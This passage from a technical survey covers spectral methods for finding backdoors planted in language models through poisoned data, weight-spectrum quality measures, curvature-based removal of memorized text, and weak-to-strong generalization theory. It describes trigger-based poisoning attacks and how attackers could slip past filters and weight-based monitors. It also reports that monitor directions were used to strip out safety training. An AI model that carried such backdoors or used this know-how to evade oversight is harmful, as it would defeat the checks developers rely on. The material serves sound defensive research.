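The filter did worse as the share of poison ε rose, although a larger ε makes a larger spike. A likely reason is the limit on how much data the filter removes. If it removes 15% of the data, it can discard many clean examples and still catch all the poison when 1% of the data is poisoned, but far fewer when 10% is. If it catches nine-tenths of the poison when 10% is poisoned, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, which was enough for an attack to succeed every time.

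At 1%, the attack's average success rate across the configurations was 97.8% when the score used one to three eigenvectors and 10.8% when it used ten or more. This fits Hayase and colleagues' explanation for images, that a weak spike ranks below several directions of ordinary variation. No configuration was best for every attack, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

The filter was less successful in a smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, using 50 eigenvectors instead of 10 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 50% for the varied trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted one. The fixed trigger still worked every time, although more than 99.9% of the data left after filtering was clean.

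*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) got better results with a different kind of spectrum. It computes the gradient of the loss for one training example at a time, with respect to the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and the method measures how evenly its 16 largest singular values share their total. If p₁, …, p₁₆ are these values scaled to sum to 1, the score is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16. The score is near 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all are equal. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The paper's explanation is that the model has to learn two things from them at once, the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

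The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the examples poisoned. In all 16 combinations, GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attack's success rate to zero. It also removed many clean examples. On WebQA, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean, though the model's accuracy on that dataset hardly fell. In each attack, the planted response was the same misleading text with a malicious link, which may be easier to detect than a subtle change of behaviour.

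All these filters need the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has only the finished model, because the attacker deleted the poisoned data or the developer never published it. It provides about 800 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with known backdoors, for testing other methods. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) assume an auditor who also lacks the training data but can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They poisoned 216 models so that each inserted content chosen by the attacker when given one type of task. Comparing the two models' hidden states or attention activations located the affected task no better than comparing their next-word predictions.

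Spectral filtering counts as a use for alignment by the standard set out at the start, since researchers tested it against deliberately planted hidden behaviour. It draws mostly on robust statistics and the idea of looking at eigenvectors. The random-matrix threshold helps explain the failures, but the defences above don't use it to decide what to remove.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

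In most of these experiments the attacker controls at least 1% of the data, which would be unrealistic for a model trained on much of the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs as models and datasets grow. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

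With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. With 100 documents the attack failed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success likewise depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

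These findings make the spectral test much harder to pass. Let k be the number of poisoned examples, so that ε = k/n. When ε is small, the spike is θ ≈ k‖μ‖²/n, and the condition θ > √(d/n) becomes

‖μ‖² > √(nd)/k.

If k is constant, the shift must grow as the fourth root of n to remain detectable. For d = 512 and k = 250, it has to exceed about 2.5 standard deviations among 5,000 examples, 14 among 5 million and 80 among 5 billion. Detection therefore gets harder as the dataset grows, even though the attacker still needs only k poisoned examples.

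As a rough example at pretraining scale, suppose that the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the experiment came in documents of 1,000 tokens, and that the analyst records 4,096 activations per document. Then n is 260 million, and the shift must exceed 64 standard deviations, which is about the length of a clean activation vector in this statistical model (√4,096 = 64).

This conclusion is an inference from the spiked model. Souly and colleagues did not measure activations or test a spectral filter, and real activations break several of the model's assumptions:

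- Clean activations don't have equal variance in all directions. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses outliers in the activation covariances of language models to find directions that carry signal, so an outlier need not come from poison. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on private learning, points out that the threshold presumes a particular shape for the bulk and has no calibrated baseline for real matrices without it.
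- Activations are not Gaussian. Hayase and colleagues found heavy tails in some directions, and a few extreme clean examples can produce an eigenvalue above the predicted edge.
- Poisoned examples need not all shift by the same vector, as the attack with several pixels shows.
- The size of the shift may itself change with the model. If a larger network responds more strongly to the trigger, the shift could grow fast enough to keep up with the data. None of these papers measures this.
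- A document doesn't have a single natural activation vector. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and averaging over all of them could dilute the effect of a short trigger.

The first and second problems mostly hurt the defender, although whitening can help with unequal variances. The fourth could benefit the defender.

Even when the spiked model is accurate, the threshold limits only what the top eigenvalue can reveal. In the example with 512 neurons and five poisoned examples, the top eigenvalue doesn't reveal the poisoning until the shift reaches 17.9. But the squared length of a clean activation vector is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and a shift of 17.9 adds 320 to it, so each poisoned example would stand out by ten standard deviations on length alone. On real images this test doesn't work well, because clean activations vary much more in length, and Tran and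 colleagues found substantial overlap between clean and poisoned examples.

A defender can also reduce n by searching subsets of the data. Image classification data comes with labels, so a defender can look for an attack on one CIFAR-10 label among 5,000 images instead of 50,000. Web text has no such labels, but a developer could group documents by source or topic. If one group contains all the poison and only a sixteenth of the dataset, the required shift halves. An attacker who expects this can spread the poisoned documents across many groups.

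Scoring each example separately, as GradSentry does, avoids dilution, since an example's gradient doesn't depend on how many clean examples surround it. The main drawback is then false alarms. On WebQA, GradSentry removed about 9% of the clean examples. At that rate, finding 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would mean throwing away about 23 million clean ones. A developer might accept that loss, but GradSentry normally chooses its cutoff from the gap between two peaks in the scores, and 250 documents would be far too few to form a peak.

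Later training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor without anyone finding it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean pretraining slowly reduced the success of an attack that switched the model's language, and their pretraining attacks did not survive fine-tuning into an assistant. They note that Hubinger and others saw backdoors persist in larger models with more realistic safety training. When attackers control the training process, theorems link some backdoors to detection problems that cryptographers believe are computationally hard. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) therefore aims to remove backdoors without detecting them.

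## Spectra of trained weights and of the loss curvature as diagnostics

An auditor who has only the finished model can compute the spectrum of every weight matrix without running any inputs through the network. Some researchers judge the quality of a whole model from these spectra, while others find that most of each spectrum looks like noise.

### Comparing trained weights with noise

The singular values of a 512 × 512 layer initialized with random weights of variance 1/512 fill a Marchenko–Pastur band from 0 to 2. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022, *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*) trained a network with three hidden layers of this size on CIFAR-10 and recomputed the singular values. Most still lay in nearly the same band, but a few had grown well beyond it.

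Thamm and colleagues also ran two finer tests of randomness. The first uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which are rarely small in a random matrix. If the average gap is 1, a gap of size s has probability density (πs/2)e^(−πs²/4), so only 0.8% of gaps are below 0.1, compared with 9.5% for numbers placed independently. All eight trained networks in the study passed this test, including the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19. The second test checks whether the entries of the singular vectors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m, as they are in a random matrix of width m. In most cases only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values failed. They conclude that most of a trained matrix remains random and that a few directions with large singular values hold what the network learned.

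A matrix can pass these tests and still contain learned information. If a network learns to copy another network with random weights, its own weights will also look random, although they encode everything it learned. Lazy training also hides what a network has learned. When Thamm and colleagues trained a lazy version of their network, the spectrum of its second layer hardly changed, yet resetting that layer to its initial weights W₀ cut test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. They recommend analyzing the difference W − W₀, which consists of a random bulk and a few strong directions. An outside auditor rarely has the initial weights from pretraining, but fine-tuning often starts from a public model, whose weights can serve as W₀.

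### An exponent as a measure of quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that in large, well-trained networks the outliers merge into a heavy tail. Above some value λ_min, the density of the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW is proportional to λ^(−α). The number of eigenvalues larger than λ then falls as λ^(−(α−1)), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ halves this number if α = 2 and divides it by eight if α = 4.

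Their software, WeightWatcher, estimates α for each layer as α = 1 + k/Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), where the sum runs over the k eigenvalues in the tail and λ_min is where the tail starts. The program tries many values of λ_min and keeps the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the observed eigenvalue distribution. In physics, power laws are typical of systems whose parts are strongly correlated. By analogy, Martin and Mahoney take an α near 2 as a sign that a layer has captured correlations in the training data at many scales, and an α far above 6 as a sign of too little training.

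Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, compared such measurements with the accuracies that developers had reported for published models. Their main score is the average over layers of α log λ_max, where λ_max is the layer's largest eigenvalue, and better models should score lower. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.89 for 19 ResNet image classifiers, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. It was −0.93 for six VGG models, and −1 for another five ResNets and for four DenseNets.

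However, λ_max alone did equally well on the three smaller groups and reached −0.79 on the 19 models, so the exponent added little. Models in such a series differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would sort them correctly. With four models, a perfect order arises by chance one time in 24. The paper also summarizes a broader comparison that began with more than 400 models but covers only 108, leaving out architectures with fewer than five models and those where the score didn't rise with test error. An average over the remaining architectures doesn't show how often the method works.

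A further difficulty is that neither measure worked for every comparison among the study's language models. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on more and better data. The average α correctly ranked GPT as worse, and some of GPT's layers reached an α of 12. The weighted score wrongly ranked GPT as better, with 7.01 against 9.62 for GPT-2 small. Among the three larger GPT-2 models, the weighted score improved with size, from 9.74 to 7.17, while the average α barely changed (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). An auditor would therefore have to know in advance which measure suits the comparison.

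### Later tests of the exponent

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the test on image classifiers, with Mahoney as a co-author. The old result held on the weights from the 2021 study. It failed on the weights that the same public library offered in May 2026, which developers had since tuned further. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, where −1 is again the ideal:

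| Models | Weighted exponent, 2021 weights | Weighted exponent, 2026 weights | New measure, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | −1.00 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| DenseNet | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| All families tested | −0.87 | +0.53 | −0.71 |

The last row covers more families in 2026 than in 2021, but the ResNet and DenseNet rows are directly comparable between the two years. Across all the 2026 models, those with worse scores tended to be more accurate.

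The new measure, a free energy, uses only the last weight matrix. Apart from a constant, it is half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Wilson and colleagues derived it from the probability that a Bayesian model with the network's trained features would assign to the training labels. It is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. A network that has to fit complicated data can't normally reach that state, and the theory predicts a best degree of heaviness, beyond which heavier tails are worse.

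The free energy also has weaknesses. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, and with only six models, even a correlation of −0.77 would arise by chance about one time in ten. It had almost no relation to accuracy for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) before the last layer. To follow an image network through training, Wilson and colleagues had to set a constant in the formula from the point at which test error was lowest, so they needed the test data that the method is meant to replace.

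There is also doubt about whether the tail is a power law. Thamm and colleagues could reject a power law in six of eight networks. In VGG19, the local exponent changed from about one to about two along the tail. They regard the fitted exponent as a rough way to compare spectra, not a real property of them. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) respond to critics who found no power law, saying that α and λ_min must be fitted together. But Thamm and colleagues used the same standard fitting package as WeightWatcher, so separate fitting probably doesn't explain their result.

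*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares several mechanisms that could produce a power law, so finding even a real one would not identify its cause. It also would not show that the network had learned anything general. Wilson and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and found that the same family of heavy-tailed curves fitted its weights.

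Martin and Hinrichs try to derive the link between the exponent α and model quality from statistical mechanics. They start from a physicists' model in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, and replace the model's weight vectors with matrices. They then write the network's accuracy as a product of quality factors, one per layer, each depending only on that layer's spectrum. In this theory, an ideal layer has α = 2 and tail eigenvalues whose product is 1, while an α below 2 suggests overfitting. The two conditions for an ideal layer largely agreed in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained ones.

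But the theory takes the measured spectrum as input. According to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), the theory also assumes that the condition on the eigenvalues holds near the best state of learning. It is therefore far from the theory that Simon and colleagues want, which would start from the training procedure and eventually explain such assumptions.

### The curvature of the loss

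The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, also has a bulk and outliers. Levent Sagun and others found in 2016 and 2017 that nearly all its eigenvalues in trained classifiers lie close to zero, with about as many large outliers as there are classes. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and training tends to drive it to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Behrooz Ghorbani and others later estimated whole spectra for networks trained on ImageNet, and Vardan Papyan traced the outliers to differences between the classes' gradients.

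The link to the classes follows from a standard approximation of a classifier's Hessian as the average of ggᵀ over the data, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose each gradient is the average for its class plus an individual part. With ten classes, the averages span at most ten directions, so they produce at most ten large eigenvalues. The individual parts are spread over millions of directions and form the bulk near zero.

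Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the same kind of averaging to separate memorized text from general ability. Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights makes the model lose that example. But each memorized example is sharp in its own direction. If one of 1,000 examples has curvature 100 in some direction and the others have none there, the average curvature in that direction is only 0.1, while a direction in which every example has curvature 1 has an average of 1. Memorization therefore lies in the flat directions of the averaged loss.

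A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it one weight matrix at a time with a method called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC needs two smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average of aaᵀ over the activations a that enter the layer, and G is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at its output. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns, A and G together have 116 million entries, while the full block of the Hessian has 1.6 × 10¹⁵. Each pair of an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A gives one component uvᵀ of the weight matrix, and the product of the two eigenvalues is that component's curvature.

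They measured A and G on about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, an open language model with public training data. In three late layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They then tested whether the model still completed passages that it had previously recited word for word:

| Change to the model | Recites training text | Recites historical quotes | Perplexity on other text |
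|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Delete flat components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Delete small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Switch off weights chosen using memorized examples | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Deleting flat components (the curvature edit) removed much more of the unfamiliar quotes than the method that learned from memorized examples. But dropping the smallest singular values of the weights, which needs no curvature and no data, did almost as well on this model. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of the quotes survived it and 39.6% survived the singular-value edit. In an image transformer that had memorized random labels for a tenth of its training images, the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the singular-value edit raised it to 67.8%.

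After the edit, the language model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74–86% on questions that required recalled facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% on the names of company chief executives, and hardly changed on common facts such as a country's largest city. Arithmetic and rare facts thus seem to depend on directions that few inputs use, even when the model has not memorized the particular answer.

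The separation is a matter of degree. In one layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. Merullo and colleagues needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They present the method as relevant to copyright and privacy, and did not test it on planted behaviour. A backdoor might also lie in flat directions, since ordinary text never uses it, but removing it with this edit would tend to damage facts and arithmetic too.

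### What fine-tuning changed

Researchers have had more success finding planted behaviour by subtracting one model's weights from another's. Fine-tuning turns a base matrix W_base into W_post, and the change ΔW = W_post − W_base leaves out what the base model had already learned. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) writes ΔW as a sum of components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and monitors the output directions uᵢ with the largest singular values σᵢ. The idea is that the strongest changes correspond to the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

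Their tool, WeightWatch, takes 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the tool records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags an input if a similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include the new value.

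If n ordinary inputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the highest on a given direction, so the newest one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same holds for the lowest. With t directions, the chance that an ordinary input sets a record on any of them and causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the tool on language models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They used three ways of planting the backdoor:

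| Training method | Types of trigger | Triggered responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 5 | 100% for four types, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 100% for two types, 93.3% for one | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

In the case with 66.7% detection, the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats and had probably widened the normal range. Detection was much better with rarer words. On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, the earlier method BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught 98.7% to 100% at a lower false-alarm rate.

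When the monitor flags a trigger, the range it treats as normal widens, so the next request with the same trigger may look normal. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean reviewing 5,000 of every million conversations.

The method also detects changes that were not meant to be hidden. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to three models that developers had trained to forget certain subjects or to block harmful content. It flagged between 36% and 95% of responses on those subjects, with false alarms below 2%. The same directions can also be used to undo the training. When the researchers steered one model along them and added a short prefix to the prompt, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 9.6% to 82.1%.

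They then audited three public chat models (OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) with no known backdoor. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common. Qwen had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, while the other models had one or two each. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The absence of a direction is less informative, since between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples in OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned politics but none of its directions did.

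This method uses linear algebra but not random matrix theory. Zhong and Raghunathan chose 20 directions per matrix because that number worked well in experiments, and they did not compare the singular values with the band that noise alone would produce. Random matrix theory could help to set the number. If fine-tuning had added independent noise of standard deviation s to every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the largest noise singular value would be near 2s√4,096 = 128s, and an auditor could inspect every direction with a singular value above that. Low-rank fine-tuning changes each matrix along only a few directions, so it produces no noise band to compare with.

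WeightWatch counts as a use for alignment by the standard set out at the start, because its developers tested it on models with planted harmful behaviour. None of these studies tested WeightWatcher's exponent on an alignment problem.

### What an auditor can learn from a spectrum alone

Singular values contain no information about the content of a behaviour. Suppose the strongest component of a layer, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Reversing its sign makes the model less likely to refuse them but leaves every singular value unchanged. The two models have the same exponent and outliers, so no score based on the spectrum can distinguish the safe model from the dangerous one.

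An auditor can learn from the singular values alone roughly how far a layer has moved from random weights. With a base model for comparison, the auditor can also learn which layers fine-tuning changed most and in how many strong directions. Finding out what a direction does requires the singular vectors and some inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan's audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger, but the monitor can still catch the trigger when somebody uses it later.

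An attacker who knew about the method could also make large harmless changes during fine-tuning, which might push the planted direction out of the top 20. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there would be no clean base model to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every triggered prompt in some models and did little better than chance in others.

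## Weak supervisors and strong students in solvable models

Spectral tests look for bad behaviour in a trained model. A separate problem arises during training, because developers shape today's assistants partly through human ratings, and people can't reliably rate work they don't understand, such as a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI, was the first large test of whether a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can become better than that supervisor. It used small language models in place of human supervisors, which let the team check the results against correct answers.

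They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, a share of 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a share of zero.

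Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero for the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the share was about 10%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak label, raised the median share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, the added term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

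### Why perfect imitation gains nothing

If the student can compute any function the supervisor can and has unlimited training examples, the function that best fits the weak labels is the supervisor's own, errors included, so the recovered share is zero. Limited data can lead to the same result. In linear regression, a student with 100 coefficients that exactly fits 100 independent outputs of a linear supervisor must have the supervisor's 100 coefficients.

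The student can therefore outperform the supervisor only if something stops it from copying the supervisor completely. Theorists have studied several possible mechanisms in models simple enough to solve.

### Stopping early

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a supervisor and a much wider student, both networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer. Neither learns new features, so both are kernel methods, as in the lazy regime. The supervisor trains on correct labels until it performs as well as its width allows.

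Let f* be the correct function, scaled so that its average square is 1, and let E be the supervisor's squared error. The supervisor's output is the best approximation to f* that its features allow. This makes it a projection of f*, so it equals (1−E)f* plus a remainder that is orthogonal to f* and has average square E(1−E). If E = 0.1, the supervisor outputs 0.9f* plus a remainder with average square 0.09. Its error is 0.01 from the shortfall in f* plus 0.09 from the remainder. A student that learned only the 0.9f* part would have an error of 0.01, or E², instead of 0.1.

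Training time can separate the two parts, because gradient descent learns each mode of the kernel at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Suppose f* lies in a mode with eigenvalue 1 and the stray part in modes with eigenvalue 0.02. At time 6 the student has learned 99.8% of the supervisor's f* part but only 11% of its stray part, and the student's error is 0.012. By time 300 the student has learned nearly all of both, and its error has risen to 0.1.

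The stray part does tend to lie in slow modes. A supervisor with m neurons can represent roughly the m modes with the largest eigenvalues, and its errors concentrate near that limit, while a simple target lies well inside it. Medvedev and colleagues proved that if the supervisor's error is E, the student's error can shrink as E² in linear networks and about E^1.49 with ReLU neurons. They also proved that the student's error is at least ¾E². If always answering zero gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.9 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.61.

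*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives a formula for the student's error at every stopping time. For targets of a single degree of complexity, the formula gives the full E² with ReLU neurons too. The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and simulations closely matched the formula. It also covers targets that mix a simple part with a small complicated part. If the complicated part is beyond the supervisor's capacity, the labels contain almost no information about it, and no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor.

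### Better features

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, consider a supervisor that is barely better than guessing. Each input is a long list of Gaussian features, and its correct label is the sign of its component along one hidden direction. Both models use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. The supervisor learns from n correct labels, and the student learns from a larger number m of the supervisor's labels. The features vary more along a few directions, including the hidden one, than along the rest, as in the spiked covariance model. This contrast is much stronger in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The student can also represent the supervisor exactly, so it could learn to imitate it.

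The supervisor learns a little of the hidden direction and a lot of clutter, spread thinly over many other directions. The student fits the labels with the smallest possible weights, which rely heavily on high-variance directions, so it strengthens the hidden direction relative to most of the clutter. If λ is the ratio of signal to clutter in the student's output, its accuracy is ½ + arctan(λ)/π, which is 53% for λ = 0.1 and 97% for λ = 10.

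Whether λ grows or shrinks with n depends on the number of weak labels, m. Suppose the student has n³ features, of which n^0.3 have n^1.5 times the variance of the others, while the supervisor has n² features, of which n^0.2 have only n^0.2 times the variance of the others. The theorem then gives a threshold of m = n^1.1. As n grows, the student's accuracy tends to 50% below the threshold and 100% above it. In some other settings, a student trained on the supervisor's n correct labels would have failed, so many weak labels helped more than a few correct ones. These settings have too few labels for the top eigenvectors of the student's data to reveal the special directions. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually with m instead of jumping.

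This is consistent with the limit of Medvedev and colleagues, which concerns squared error. A student that outputs 0.01f* has a squared error of 0.98, but its output always has the right sign.

Good features can also make exact fitting harmless in regression. In an example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor's only useful feature mixes the correct answer with noise, and the supervisor's error is 0.4. The student has a clean version of that feature and many other, faint features. It uses the faint features to memorize the noise in the weak labels, which hardly affects its output on new inputs. The student's error is 0.16, the square of the supervisor's.

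### Labels that leave things out

*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) analyzes whether a student can learn better from weak labels than from correct ones. The student is a linear regression with more features than training examples and no penalty on large coefficients. The weak supervisor has the right coefficients for some features and ignores the others.

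The formula for kernel learning curves explains why such a supervisor can help. Lᵢ is again the fraction of feature i that the student learns, Ω is ΣLᵢ²/n, and vᵢ is now the feature's share of the target. The feature contributes (1−Lᵢ)²vᵢ/(1−Ω) to the error if the labels include it, and vᵢ if they leave it out. Leaving it out is therefore better when (1−Lᵢ)² > 1−Ω, which is true of low-variance features that the student would barely learn anyway.

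In the earlier kernel example (variance i⁻² and vᵢ = i^(−1.5), with no noise in the labels), the best supervisor of this kind keeps about as many features as there are training examples. With a very large number of features, the formula gives a student error about 36% lower than with correct labels. But this reduction is the same at every n, and the error falls as n^(−0.5) with either set of labels. Ildiz and colleagues proved that even the best possible supervisor can't improve this exponent, and that correct labels are best once there are more examples than features.

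They also fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10 labels from three small convolutional networks. The students beat their supervisors every time but never matched the same network trained on correct labels, probably because real weak models don't leave out the particular features whose omission would help the student.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent can improve if both models have a ridge penalty. In some cases the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's doesn't fall at all with more data. The improvement disappears if the supervisor is already optimally tuned. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler ridge model, in which the student improves on the supervisor by compensating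 for a penalty that was too small. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, the student never outperforms the supervisor. Some of the gain in these models thus comes from correcting the supervisor's poorly chosen penalty.

A shortage of weak labels can have the same effect as a penalty. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the supervisor and student have the same features and are fully trained without a penalty. The student misses the signal if it has too few weak labels and copies the supervisor's noise if it has too many. Between these extremes it can beat the supervisor, and the paper calculates this range from the eigenvalues and the noise level.

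### Checks on language models

The experiments of Burns and colleagues broadly fit this picture. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers peaked raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But the theories were built later to explain such results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

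The number of weak labels also matters in language models. In a large 2025 study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and others found that beyond some point more labels from the supervisor reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger than the supervisor. This matches the upper end of the calculated range, but it tests only the shape of the curve, since nobody had calculated the threshold for those models beforehand.

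*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also tests its bounds on language models, reports that the experiments supported its theory, and warns against training too long on weak labels. The exponents and thresholds in the random-matrix analyses are harder to check, because they depend on eigenvalues and target coefficients that nobody knows for a task such as judging chatbot answers. Wu and Sahai tested their analysis on simulated data, and Ildiz and colleagues tested theirs on simulations and images.

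Choosing when to stop training is difficult in practice. Burns and colleagues call stopping by correct answers "cheating", because a supervisor who had those answers wouldn't need weak labels. Stopping by the weak labels lost 10 of the 15 points. Oliveira and Paquette's calculation is more encouraging, since any stopping time in a wide window gives a large gain if the supervisor can represent the whole target, but finding the window requires some idea of how complicated the target is.

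Two analyses drop the assumption that features stay fixed. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student network learns features from the labels of a linear supervisor. When labels are scarce, the student also fits the supervisor's errors, which is harmful unless the signal is strong enough for the number of labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a two-layer student with pretrained features for many tasks. The student learns one task's feature from weak labels for that task and keeps its features for the other tasks, which its specialized supervisor never had.

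### When the supervisor's errors are systematic

All these gains depend on where the supervisor's errors lie. In the early-stopping example, the student shed the stray part because it lay in slow modes. If it lay instead in a mode with eigenvalue 2, the student would learn it faster than the correct function, and the student's error would be above the supervisor's 0.1 at every stopping time. The student can do well even when the errors are not random. Wu and Sahai's supervisor makes errors that the student could reproduce exactly, but they are scattered over directions that the student's features barely emphasize.

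Human errors may be of the harmful kind. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a language model can quickly learn that simple pattern. Burns and colleagues found in initial experiments that students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. They expect future models, trained on so much human text, to be very good at predicting what people will say, and warn that such a model might give the answer its human supervisor would give. Their own students had no comparable training in imitating small language models, which may have inflated the results.

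How this changes with scale is uncertain. In their experiments, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. The forum post *weak to strong generalization* argues that a student treats these errors as noise at first but will eventually be strong enough to model them, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. If that is right, the favourable trend could reverse in much stronger models.

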